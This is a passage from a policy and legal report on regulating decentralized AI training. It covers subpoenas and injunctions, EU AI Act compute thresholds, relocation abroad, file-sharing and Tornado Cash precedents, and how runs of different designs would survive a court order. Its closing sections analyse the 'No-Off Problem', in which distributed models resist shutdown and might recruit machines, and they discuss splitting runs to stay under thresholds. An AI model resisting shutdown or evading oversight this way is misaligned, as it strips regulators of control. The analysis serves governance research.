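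A state may be able to enforce its orders against founders who are neither its citizens nor its residents if they visit or do business there. In September 2021 a process server for the SEC handed subpoenas to Do Kwon, the South Korean head of Terraform Labs, at a conference in New York. Terraform was a Singapore company, and the SEC was investigating a supposedly decentralized protocol for trading tokens that tracked American share prices. A federal appeals court enforced the subpoenas in 2022, citing the company's American staff, customers and business partners.

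A state can also make rules for foreign companies that sell into its market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that a company offering a general-purpose AI model in the EU has duties under the AI Act wherever it is established. However, fines are harder to collect from companies with no money in Europe.

### Subpoenas, injunctions, fines and charges

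A government would probably begin with a subpoena, which compels someone to testify or hand over documents, because it can't draft other useful orders without knowing who runs the servers. A company must produce the records it controls even if it keeps them abroad. In the early 1980s an American grand jury demanded records from commodity trader Marc Rich's Swiss company, and a judge fined the company $50,000 for each day it refused. A subpoena to Prime Intellect could reveal who INTELLECT-1's anonymous providers were and who held the credentials for its network.

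An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a judge to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail. Once people have actual notice of the injunction, it binds:

- the parties to the case
- their officers, agents, employees and attorneys
- anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them

If a court had ordered Prime Intellect to end the INTELLECT-2 run, the order would have bound the engineers who ran the orchestrator, even if the lawsuit named only the company. A contributor in Ohio who read the order and helped the company continue in secret would also have been in contempt of court, as would a friend who took over the servers on the founders' behalf. A stranger who downloaded the published software and began a separate run for their own reasons probably would not have been, because a court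 cannot "enjoin the world at large", as Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1930.

The order would have the same legal effect on a contributor in Norway who knowingly helped the company, but an American court could do little to punish someone who had no property in the United States and never went there.

INTELLECT-1 lasted 42 days and Pluralis-8B about six weeks, so either run could have ended long before a trial. But a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if the harm is urgent. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, which gives the government time to ask for a longer one.

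Judges can punish contempt with daily fines or with jail until the person complies. Criminal charges require an existing offense and usually proof that the accused knew the conduct was wrong. Willful violations of US export controls carry up to 20 years in prison. US prosecutors have already charged developers of decentralized software under other laws.

None of these instruments creates a duty. Even if a training run seems dangerous, a judge can ban it only after finding that it breaks some law or that a statute permits the ban. The law need not be about AI. For example, the order that led to Anthropic's model shutdown in June 2026 rested on export controls. Those controls would be weaker against a project that publishes its weights, because US export rules generally do not cover technology that its owner has already made public.

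### What the AI statutes require

The table lists the main AI statutes that could apply to these projects, as of December 2026.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Companies that put such a model on the EU market; the Commission's guide is 10²³ FLOP | Technical documentation; information for developers who build on the model; copyright policy; public summary of training data | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
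| EU AI Act: models with systemic risk | The same companies, if the model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP or the Commission designates it | Notice to the Commission; safety tests; risk reduction; incident reports; cybersecurity | As above |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Safety framework; transparency reports; incident reports; whistleblower protection | In force since January 2026 |
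| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Safety plan; incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

California's law covers anyone who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one, which fits a company that organizes a training run on other people's machines. Frontier developers with too little revenue to count as large under the law must still publish a transparency report when they release a frontier model and report serious incidents within 15 days. But the law's fines, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers.

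Congress has passed no comparable statute. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state laws. As Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out, neither the order nor the proposed policy statement is a statute. The laws of California and New York therefore stand unless a court strikes them down.

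The bill with the best prospects is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a draft they circulated in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years. The July bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill covers only developers training models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

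Democrats won both chambers in November, and it is unclear what they will pass. The outcome matters less for decentralized projects than for OpenAI or Google, because the federal bill and the two state laws all have thresholds of 10²⁶ training operations. None of them would apply to a run the size of Covenant-72B.

### Who answers for a model that many people trained

The EU's rules have a much lower threshold. They apply to a model's "provider", the person or organization that develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A provider that releases a model for free still has these duties if the release is part of a commercial activity. The Commission counts uploading a model to a public repository for download in the EU as putting it on the market.

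Under the Commission's guidelines, if many people or organizations develop a model for a consortium and the consortium puts it on the market, the provider is "usually the coordinator". The consortium itself might be the provider instead, and the Commission says that each case needs its own assessment.

Covenant AI would probably be the provider of Covenant-72B even without this example, because it designed the run, published the weights and named the model. The 70 or more participants would not each need a copyright policy. By the same reasoning, Pluralis would be the provider of Pluralis-8B, and Prime Intellect the provider of INTELLECT-1. Calling a project a community effort therefore does little to spread the legal duties among its participants.

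The guidelines are less helpful for a training run with no operator. The Commission could treat the consortium as the provider, but a consortium with no legal form has no bank account and no one to receive official letters. The Commission might then look for whoever released the model under their own name. Someone who only re-uploaded weights that others had trained would not clearly fit the definition of a provider, since they neither developed the model nor had it developed.

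A developer outside the EU can avoid becoming the provider by clearly excluding the EU from its model's distribution and use. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the provider. Covenant AI released its weights under the Apache license, which lets anyone use them anywhere, so it did not exclude the EU.

The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

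### Two runs set against the thresholds

For large language models, the Commission suggests the estimate used in the earlier table of runs, C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of weights and D the number of text tokens. The 6 comes from about two operations per weight to process each token, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion weights and Jaghouar and colleagues trained it on 1 trillion tokens:

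6 × (1 × 10¹⁰) × (1 × 10¹²) = 6 × 10²² FLOP

Covenant-72B had 72 billion weights and Lidin and colleagues trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens:

6 × (7.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

Covenant AI later trained the model on another 14.8 billion tokens to make it useful as a chatbot, which added only about 1%.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
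| Compared with 10²³ (EU, general-purpose) | 60% of the threshold | 4.8 times the threshold |
| Compared with 10²⁵ (EU, systemic risk) | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| Compared with 10²⁶ (California, New York, FRONTIER Act) | 0.06% | 0.48% |
| Release | Late 2024 | March 2026 |
| Probable duties | None now; arguable from August 2027 | EU copyright policy and summary of training data |

The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, and an error of that size would not move either model across a threshold. The earlier estimates for the other two runs put Consilience above 10²³ and Pluralis-8B below it.

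INTELLECT-1 may count as a general-purpose model even though it falls below the 10²³ figure. That figure is only an indication, and a model below it can still count if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. A recital in the AI Act also suggests that models with at least a billion weights, trained on a large amount of data, should count, and INTELLECT-1 has ten billion. But its test scores were modest. In Lidin and colleagues' tests, it answered 32.7% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where guessing would score about 25%. If the model counts, Prime Intellect has until August 2027 to comply, because it released the model before the duties began.

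Training Covenant-72B took well over 10²³ operations, and the model came out after the duties began, so Covenant AI had to comply at once. The company can probably claim the exemptions for open-source models, which remove the duties to keep technical documentation for regulators, prepare information for companies that build on the model, and appoint a representative in the EU. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, release the model under a license that lets anyone use, change and share it, and not charge for it.

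The license and the weights satisfy the first conditions. Covenant's participants earned tokens for training the model, and those tokens did not buy access to it. That should not count as charging for the model, although the Commission did not discuss tokens. A project would probably lose the exemptions if it let only token holders use its model, or if it kept the weights divided among contributors, as Pluralis's design allows, and never published them.

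The exemptions do not remove the duties to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of the training data. The policy must respect copyright owners' decisions to opt out of having their work used for training. Covenant AI drew nearly all of its text from DCLM, a large collection of web pages compiled by other researchers. It could easily name DCLM in the summary, but checking the collection for opt-outs would be much more work.

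An open-source model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP loses the exemptions. Covenant-72B would have needed 21 times as much training compute to reach that threshold. If decentralized runs kept growing twentyfold a year, one would cross 10²⁵ FLOP about a year after Covenant-72B and 10²⁶ less than a year later, but the runs of 2026 were growing more slowly.

A project might try to stay under a threshold by dividing its run among many small groups. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring" and warn that methods which synchronize rarely make it easier. INTELLECT-1's servers exchanged their work only once every 38 minutes, so a cloud company would have had little to notice. Splitting a run can hide its size, but it does not change the legal total. When a developer creates a model by averaging several sets of weights, the Commission adds up the compute that went into all of them to decide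 whether the model poses systemic risk.

Open projects are in one respect easier to check than the large laboratories. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* observes that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have no independent way to verify the compute figures that developers report. Decentralized projects often publish their weights, token counts and participation records, so outsiders can calculate the compute themselves.

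Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-3 raises a different problem because it started as another company's model. The Commission's indicative rule is that a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification took more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company can't learn or estimate the original figure, the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². Prime Intellect's 512 GPUs could have performed about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations in two months, assuming they ran at half their peak speed. But that total includes side experiments and the generation of practice answers. For a model without systemic risk, only compute that directly changes the weights is counted, so Prime Intellect would need to break down its compute use to know whether it has duties as a provider.

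### Whether the EU would enforce duties this small

The EU's AI Office gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can also request documents, test models and demand changes, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a startup, the €15 million limit would apply. That would exceed 40% of Nous Research's annualized revenue, although the AI Act requires fines to be proportionate.

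The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. The Commission did not name the companies. Publishing that summary is one of the two duties that Covenant AI still has for Covenant-72B, so small open-source developers cannot assume that the office will pursue only the largest companies.

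The office was nevertheless short of staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a finding by the research group Pour Demain that the office's planned staff and budget looked inadequate. The office is unlikely to put a missing data summary for a 72-billion-weight model ahead of the safety of the most advanced systems. If it fined a company with no property in Europe, it would have trouble collecting. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825, "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another", and American courts still generally follow that rule. The office could still tell the provider to withdraw its model from the EU market, and could pressure the websites that distribute it there.

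### If only the company moves

A decentralized project might try to escape American law by converting its Delaware corporation into a Cayman Islands company. Delaware allows this, but the company must agree to accept legal papers in Delaware for lawsuits over obligations that arose before it left. A lawsuit over an earlier training run could therefore still go ahead.

The company behind later runs would no longer be incorporated in Delaware, but its principal place of business might not change. If the managers still worked in San Francisco, California courts could hear any claim against the new company, and police could still arrest its officers there. US tax law also discourages moves made only on paper. If the old shareholders own at least 80% of the new foreign company, the United States generally keeps taxing it as an American company unless it has substantial business in its new country.

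Moving abroad would not change a developer's duties under the EU AI Act either, because they depend on the model's release in the EU. Covenant AI's duties would be the same in Delaware, Singapore or the Cayman Islands. The Act is the only AI statute that clearly applies to any of these runs.

### If the founders move too

Moving abroad makes a real difference when the managers leave as well. Under *Daimler*, American courts would then lose general jurisdiction over the company, which is the power to hear any claim against it, wherever the claim arose. The government would have to connect its case to something in the United States, such as customers, contributors or rented machines.

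This would often be easy for the existing projects. Pluralis limited delay to 80 milliseconds in its 2026 run, so most of the machines were probably in North America. With its managers in Zurich, an American court could still have ordered the owners of machines in the United States to disconnect them, if some law justified the order. Pluralis could have avoided this by also moving its servers to Europe and recruiting contributors near them, but it would have needed enough suitable hardware there.

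Founders who are US citizens would still owe US taxes and have to obey US sanctions after moving abroad, and a US court could summon them as one summoned Blackmer. To bring an unwilling founder back for trial, the government would need the host country to extradite them. Most extradition treaties require the conduct to be a serious crime in both countries. Fraud meets that test almost everywhere, and Montenegro extradited Do Kwon to the United States on fraud charges at the end of 2024. If the US later required a license to train a model, training without one would probably not meet the test in any country that had no similar rule.

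### If the host country refuses to help

Marc Rich's case shows how far a host country that is reluctant to cooperate can protect someone. He had left for Switzerland by the time American prosecutors charged him in 1983 with tax evasion and illegal trading with Iran. Swiss authorities seized company records to stop them from leaving the country, and Switzerland declined to extradite him. He never stood trial, and President Clinton pardoned him in 2001. But his companies still wanted to do business in the United States, and they pleaded guilty and paid roughly $200 million.

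A decentralized project that moved to a protective country would also remain exposed through its business ties, and some projects have many more of these ties than others.

**Chips.** Every run whose hardware is known used Nvidia GPUs. The United States controls exports of advanced chips, including many made abroad with American technology. Kryś and colleagues argue that these controls will stay relevant because the new training methods change how chips can work together but do not reduce the number needed. They suggest extending the controls to the networking equipment that links chips inside a server. The controls are weaker against a run as small as Covenant's, because contributors already own many such chips. The controls alone also do not let officials check where a chip goes after its sale.

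**Hosting.** Cloudflare and Amazon, which the Covenant and Pluralis runs relied on, are American companies, and so is Hugging Face, where Prime Intellect published INTELLECT-1. An American order to these firms would work wherever the project's founders lived, and replacing the firms mid-run would take time.

**Customers and payments.** Prime Intellect and Nous Research sell services to customers, many of them presumably American. Nous Research accepts payment cards and, in some countries, direct debits, and it lets people sign in through other companies' accounts. Sanctions on a relocated company would cut off most of these arrangements, because American banks and card networks could not deal with it. A protocol that paid contributors only in tokens would lose less, but its contributors would still need an exchange to turn the tokens into ordinary money.

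Commercially successful projects would therefore lose the most by moving abroad. A small research group with donated chips and no revenue would lose less, but it would also find it harder to train a large model.

### Home states that choose not to act

A home government that does not want to regulate the projects may give them more freedom than they would get by moving abroad. Utah is an example, although none of these projects is known to be based there. In 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a law for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for those earning at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that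 it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent, but it died in the state senate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia plans to try again.

Utah's legislature decided not to use the state's jurisdiction over companies at home there. The British government has also held back, relying on voluntary testing by its AI Security Institute, so being registered in London does not by itself subject Gensyn Limited to a British licensing rule for AI training.

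Other governments can only partly make up for an unwilling home state. The EU can regulate what reaches its market, but its officials can't enter an office in San Francisco. California can regulate companies there whatever Utah does. But if Congress overrode state AI laws without replacing them, California could lose that power even if no company moved. An unwilling government can also change its mind faster than a company can move. An administration that opposes new AI laws can still use export controls, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026.

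### An agreement between the United States and China

If the two countries agreed to limit AI training and each passed laws to carry out the agreement, together they could bind companies incorporated or run in either country, people living there, and machines on their territory. These laws would cover Nous Research, Prime Intellect and Gensyn, Inc., and most of the cloud companies that the runs have used. They would also make it easier to stop 0G Labs' work with China Mobile, which neither government could be sure of stopping alone.

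The agreement would not bind other countries, because a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. It would not cover Gensyn Limited in London, the Gensyn Foundation in the Cayman Islands or INTELLECT-2's contributors in Northern Europe. A project could move its company, managers and servers to a third country and recruit contributors there. American chip controls would give the two governments some influence over that country, but the controls depend on knowing who ends up with the chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, helped to supply restricted chips to China.

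The two governments would also have to decide how large a training run must be for the agreement to cover it. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would exclude every decentralized run so far. A much lower threshold would include them, but compliance would be very hard to verify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software can recognize AI training in a cooperative data center with 95% accuracy, but that accuracy falls when developers spread the work over several providers. Electricity use can reveal a large cluster, but a Covenant participant with eight B200 chips would draw only about 14 kilowatts.

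Chips that count their own operations would make verification easier. The same paper cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough to be in use. Until then, the two governments would mostly have to rely on company records, which they could demand from a firm in San Francisco but not from one that had moved to a third country.

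## What would continue if the company were stopped

If a court uses home-state law to order a company to end a training run, and the company obeys, the run stops only if the company was doing something that nobody else can or will do. Courts and governments have acted against the people behind Napster, Grokster and Tornado Cash, and in each case some part of the network kept working.

### Napster and Grokster

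Napster, a music-sharing service that opened in 1999, depended on a central index. Each user's software sent Napster's servers a list of the songs on that user's computer. When someone searched for a song, the servers returned the addresses of users who had it, and the file then went directly from one user to the other. Napster stored no music, but its users could not find any without the index.

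Record companies sued Napster. On 12 February 2001 a federal appeals court in San Francisco held that the company was probably liable for its users' copying, because it knew about the copying, contributed to it and could have blocked the people responsible. The trial judge then ordered Napster to block songs that the record companies identified. Its filters missed some, so Napster took the service offline in July 2001, and the judge would not let it return until the filters worked completely. Napster filed for bankruptcy in 2002 without reopening its free service.

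The songs stayed on users' computers, and many users moved to networks with no central index. One was Gnutella, in which a search passes from each computer to its neighbors. Programmers at Nullsoft, which AOL owned, had published the first Gnutella program in March 2000. AOL made them withdraw it within about a day, but people had already downloaded copies, which other programmers studied to write compatible software.

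Grokster and StreamCast distributed free programs for sharing files over networks of this kind. In April 2003 a federal judge in Los Angeles ruled in their favor. He found that if both companies had closed and switched off all their computers, users could have kept sharing files with little or no interruption. An appeals court agreed in 2004 that the companies were not liable for copying they could not control.

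The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that decision on 27 June 2005. It held that a company that distributes a product with the aim of promoting copyright infringement is liable for the resulting infringement. The companies had courted former Napster users, had not tried to filter out copyrighted files, and sold advertising that earned more as use grew. Grokster, a company from the Caribbean island of Nevis, settled that November. It accepted a $50 million judgment and stopped distributing its program, but it could not remove the copies on users' computers.

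Grokster's inability to stop its users did not protect it from liability. The rule in that case is about copyright, and it applies only when someone else has broken the law. The main AI statutes do not forbid anyone to contribute to a training run, so a company like Prime Intellect has nothing unlawful to promote. If a state banned some runs, a company that advertised its software as a way around the ban would create the kind of evidence that decided the Grokster case.

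### Tornado Cash after the sanctions

Tornado Cash has no operator that can switch off its main function. It is a mixer, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. A user pays a fixed sum, such as 10 ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain), into a pool shared with many other people. Later the user withdraws the same sum to a new address by giving a mathematical proof that one of the deposits was theirs, without revealing which. Programs on the blockchain, called smart contracts, hold the pools and check the proofs. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the pool contracts, but they kept a website that made the contracts easier to use.

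On 8 August 2022, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use it. The U.S. Treasury (2022) said that people had laundered more than $7 billion through Tornado Cash since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by Lazarus, a North Korean state hacking group.

*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that the number of transactions fell by about 72% after the sanctions and stayed low. The price of TORN, the token whose holders vote on the project, fell by a third over about four weeks. Yet people were still depositing more than they withdrew, so every pool except the largest came to hold more money than before the sanctions. A larger pool hides each of the mixer's users better.

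Someone also has to put each transaction into a block. On Ethereum, specialists called builders choose most of the contents. After the announcement, the share of blocks that included Tornado Cash transactions generally rose. After a federal court in Texas upheld the sanctions in August 2023, some large builders began to leave those transactions out, and two builders then produced more than half of the blocks that still included them. These blocks earned lower fees than others, so Brownworth and colleagues conclude that the builders were acting on principle. They also conclude that Ethereum's resistance to censorship is fragile, because it depended on so few firms.

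On 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the Texas ruling. The sanctions law lets the Treasury block property, and the court held that an unchangeable smart contract is not property because nobody can own it or exclude anyone from using it. *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* quotes the court as saying that, whatever OFAC did, "the immutable smart contracts continue operating". Even the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money. OFAC had designated Tornado Cash a second time in November 2022, according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*, but removed it from the list on 21 March 2025.

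The ruling would help few training projects. The law firm BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* notes that many decentralized networks keep some control over their services, and that a contract someone can change could still count as property. A blockchain program that a company can pause, like the one Nous Research uses for Psyche, would probably be such a contract. The court also left open whether the Treasury could sanction Tornado Cash as an organization, according to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*.

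### The cases against the developers

The contracts kept operating, but two of the three founders went on trial. Dutch authorities arrested Alexey Pertsev, a Russian living in Amsterdam, days after the sanctions. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. Blockworks' *Alexey Pertsev found guilty of money laundering, faces 64 months in prison* gives the sum in the indictment as $1.2 billion, while Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* gives it as $2.2 billion.

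Pertsev left detention in early 2025 to prepare his appeal. *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026), by the DeFi Education Fund, which campaigns for decentralized finance, reports that the appeal still had no date in 2026 and that a hearing was hoped for in 2027. His lawyer, Judith de Boer, said that people were still using the contracts, and asked whether someone who cannot change a program should be responsible forever for what others do with it.

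The appeal may depend on the website. L33tz's *Pertsev Appeal* relays one attendee's account of a preparatory hearing. Prosecutors had said that most transactions came through the site, a part of the service that the developers could change. At the hearing, the defense objected that this claim rested on only 123 records, all handled in one week by a single relayer (a service that submits users' withdrawals for them). Users could also reach the contracts without the website.

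American authorities arrested Roman Storm in August 2023. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted him on a charge concerning unlicensed money transmission but could not agree on the charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. He asked the judge to acquit him. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that she had not yet ruled on the request in late August 2026, when she set the retrial on the other two charges for 26 April 2027. He faces up to five years in prison on the existing conviction, and the DeFi Education Fund notes that the judge could delay sentencing until after the retrial.

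At a hearing in April 2026 the judge asked whether creating Tornado Cash was a crime in itself, and the prosecutor said no. According to Crypto Valley Journal, the government argues that Storm deployed, maintained and updated the service and collected millions in fees while he knew that sanctioned hackers were using it. If courts accept that distinction, founders who publish training software and then leave would be safer than founders who keep fixing a training run while it is in progress.

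The remaining founder, Roman Semenov, has not stood trial. OFAC (2025) kept him on the sanctions list when it removed Tornado Cash, and its notice lists his location as Dubai.

### Why training is harder to leave running

Tornado Cash supports the idea that a network can keep running after its founders no longer control it, but its contracts were already complete when the developers gave up control. A song on Napster was also complete, and a user who had downloaded it needed nothing more from anyone. A training run, by contrast, takes weeks to produce its model, and many people have to cooperate throughout.

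In each round, every machine needs text that the others are not using. A run like Covenant's uses roughly four terabytes of text, which someone has to store and divide among the machines. Someone also has to reject faulty updates and give newcomers a recent checkpoint.

Runs also break. Prime Intellect went back to an earlier checkpoint during INTELLECT-1, and Covenant AI reduced the size of its shared step when progress stalled. People decided on these changes after looking at the results, and everyone then had to adopt them.

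Contributors also need a reason to wait, because the model is of little use until training ends, whereas Napster's users got a song within minutes. A contributor who could rent out eight chips at $3 an hour each gives up $576 a day, or about $23,000 over 40 days. Some people will give that much to a cause, as INTELLECT-1's donors did, but contributors who had been paid might not stay without pay.

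Losing participants also harms a training run more than a file-sharing network. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* simulates, on one GPU, machines whose updates arrive late or never. The model's error was 1.910 when all updates arrived in time and 1.913 when 86% did. At 61% the error rose to 2.160, and the paper reports that quality fell sharply below about 60%. However, a run in which 22% of updates arrived did better than one in which 50% did, so the number of updates cannot fully explain the results. In an earlier test in which none arrived, the model learned nothing.

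### An order on day 20 of a 60-day run

A hypothetical Delaware company with staff in San Francisco starts a 60-day training run on 100 identical machines. The company owns 10 of them, other people in the United States own 40, and people abroad own 50. Each machine holds a full copy of the model, and the software publishes a checkpoint every day. On day 20 a federal court orders the company to stop. This example assumes that some statute supports the order. Like other injunctions, the order covers the company, its staff and anyone who knowingly helps them, but not every contributor.

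If the company's own servers assign the work and combine the updates, as in INTELLECT-2, its engineers switch them off and training ends within minutes. The contributors' machines finish the text they are working on and wait. But each contributor still has the model as it stood on day 20. If the company had published its server software, one of them could rent a server, load that copy and invite the others to continue. That person would be the operator of a new run, identifiable from the rental contract, and a court in their country could summon them. If they were acting for the company, the original order would cover them as well.

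Suppose instead that a program on a public blockchain admits contributors, starts each round and pays them, and that the company holds a key that can pause or change the program. The run would continue if the company's computers were switched off, because the blockchain's operators would keep the program going. The court would have to order the company to use its key, which would pause the run with one transaction. Bittensor's developers used comparable control to halt their network within minutes in 2024.

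The company might have destroyed its key on day 10. This might have been lawful before the order, but would have been contempt of court after it. The program would then continue as written for as long as it could pay. If the company had deposited 6 million tokens at the start and the program paid out 100,000 a day, 4 million would remain on day 20, enough for the rest of the run. If the company had been adding a week's pay at a time, the money would run out on day 21. Even a full deposit would be worth less if the token's price fell on news of the order, as TORN's did after the sanctions.

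The government could also press the blockchain's block producers to leave out the program's transactions, but evidence from Ethereum suggests that this would achieve little unless almost all of them complied. Brownworth and colleagues cite earlier research which found that sanctions delayed Tornado Cash transactions by only seconds, and a delay that short would hardly slow a run that synchronizes every 20 minutes.

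In a peer-to-peer run with no key holder, the contributors' software would do everything, from admitting machines and dividing the text to checking updates and passing checkpoints along. Kryś and colleagues describe such a network, in which machines verify one another's work with cryptographic proofs and a new machine gets instructions from its peers. Nobody has yet trained a large shared model this way with strangers taking part.

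The company would obey by withdrawing its 10 machines and ending its work on the software. If the owners of the other 40 American machines also withdrew them, fearing that they would be stopped next, 50 machines would remain. The remaining 40 days of work would then take 80, and the run would finish on day 100 instead of day 60. If half of the foreign owners also left because the token had lost value, the remaining 25 machines would need 160 days and would finish on day 180. New contributors could shorten that, but other developers might release better models for free before the run finished.

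A run without a leader would also be hard to repair. If the model's error started to rise on day 30, contributors could agree to restart from the day 28 version of the model and train in smaller steps, but no one could make them. If only half of them did, the run would split into two, each with half the machines. If one programmer published a fix that everybody adopted, that programmer would be doing the company's old job and could receive the next legal order.

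The table shows how the three designs would differ on the day after the order.

| Design | If the company obeys | If the company refuses | What someone else would need to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-run servers | Training has stopped | The court can order the hosting firm to disconnect the servers | A checkpoint, the server software, a new server and willing contributors |
| Blockchain program with a company key | One transaction has paused the run | Officers face fines or jail; an agency that seized the key could pause the run itself | A checkpoint and a new copy of the program under a different key |
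| Peer-to-peer, no key holder | Up to 90 machines are still training | The run keeps up to 10 more machines and a team to repair it | Enough contributors who stay, and someone to fix faults |

These examples assume that the training run is public. If people deliberately hid a run from regulators, a government would first have to find it.

### Long's "No-Off Problem"

Alexander Long, the founder of Pluralis, thinks that nobody might be able to switch off a model like the ones his company hopes to make possible. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, imagines a network whose participants train a model together and each own a share of it. They hold different pieces, and customers can use the model only through the network. His argument runs as follows:

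1. When a model runs in a data center, a few people can cut its power.
2. When a model is spread over a network, it keeps operating as long as the machines still online can hold all of it.
3. The participants earn money from the model, so they are reluctant to leave, and newcomers have a reason to replace those who do. A model that could influence people might also recruit more machines.
4. To stop a dangerous model, all the participants would therefore have to withdraw their computing power within a short time.

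Long's conclusion is somewhat too strong, because losing any one piece would stop the model. Suppose a network of 105 machines splits a model into 7 pieces, with 15 machines holding each piece. If 80% of the machines left at random, the chance that a given piece lost all its holders would be 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%. The chance that all seven pieces survived would be (1 − 0.035)⁷, or about 78%. That would fall to 20% if 90% of the machines left, and to about 1% if 95% left. A government would not need to persuade everyone to leave, and it could improve its odds by finding the 15 machines that held one piece. It would still fail if anyone had a saved copy of that piece and was willing to bring it back.

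Long suggests that, in an emergency, a government or anyone else could stop a training run by paying to join it again and again and submitting bad updates until the model was ruined. The cost would depend on how the network checked work. In one scheme he considers, contributors put down a deposit, the network recalculates a sample of their updates, and anyone caught cheating loses the deposit. If the network checked one update in ten and the deposit were $1,000, each bad update would cost the attacker $100 on average. But if the network could check every update cheaply and almost perfectly, it would reject the bad ones. Long thinks the only option left might then be physical, such as disrupting communications.

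The brake would work on a run in progress but not on a finished model, because no one is still updating its weights. The No-Off Problem is more serious for finished models, because training needs many machines at once for weeks, whereas the 105-machine network could keep its model running on as few as seven machines if they held the right pieces of it.

Kryś and colleagues cite Long's paper and agree that the problem has no clear solution yet. They worry that peer-to-peer networks would remove "shutdownability", by which they mean the ability to stop both a model's training and its use. They think publishing a model's weights does less damage than such networks would, because serving a large model to many people still takes clusters of specialized chips. Most people cannot afford these clusters, so a government can act against whoever owns them. A network that pooled small machines could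 remove that point of control too.

Long replies that such networks would be safer overall than today's companies. Everyone could see the training data and methods, so a hidden flaw would be easier to find, and participants would have to approve any change to the model. No one could secretly strip away the safeguards, because no one could take the weights out of the network. But the people approving changes would also be earning money from the model, and those who saw a danger could not stop it if enough of the others preferred to carry on.

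Another reply is that the network Long describes does not exist. In 2024 he listed five properties that large-scale decentralized training would need, including tolerance of malicious participants and the ability to use machines of different speeds, and noted that no system had all five. He also wrote that nobody had an effective way to prove that a contributor had trained honestly on a frontier model. In Pluralis-8B, his company held every piece of the model and could have stopped the run by itself.

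Today's decentralized models also don't seem capable enough to resist being stopped, since training them took about a thousandth as much computation as training a frontier model. That could change, since Epoch AI expects better methods and hardware to keep decentralized runs from falling very far behind the frontier.

The participants' income is a weak point in any such network. It comes from people who buy the token or access to the model, and a government can act against those buyers and the exchanges. Sanctions on Tornado Cash cut its use by almost three-quarters, although its contracts kept running. Some use continued, however, and a network with a few dozen committed participants might survive on much less income.

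### Once the weights are public

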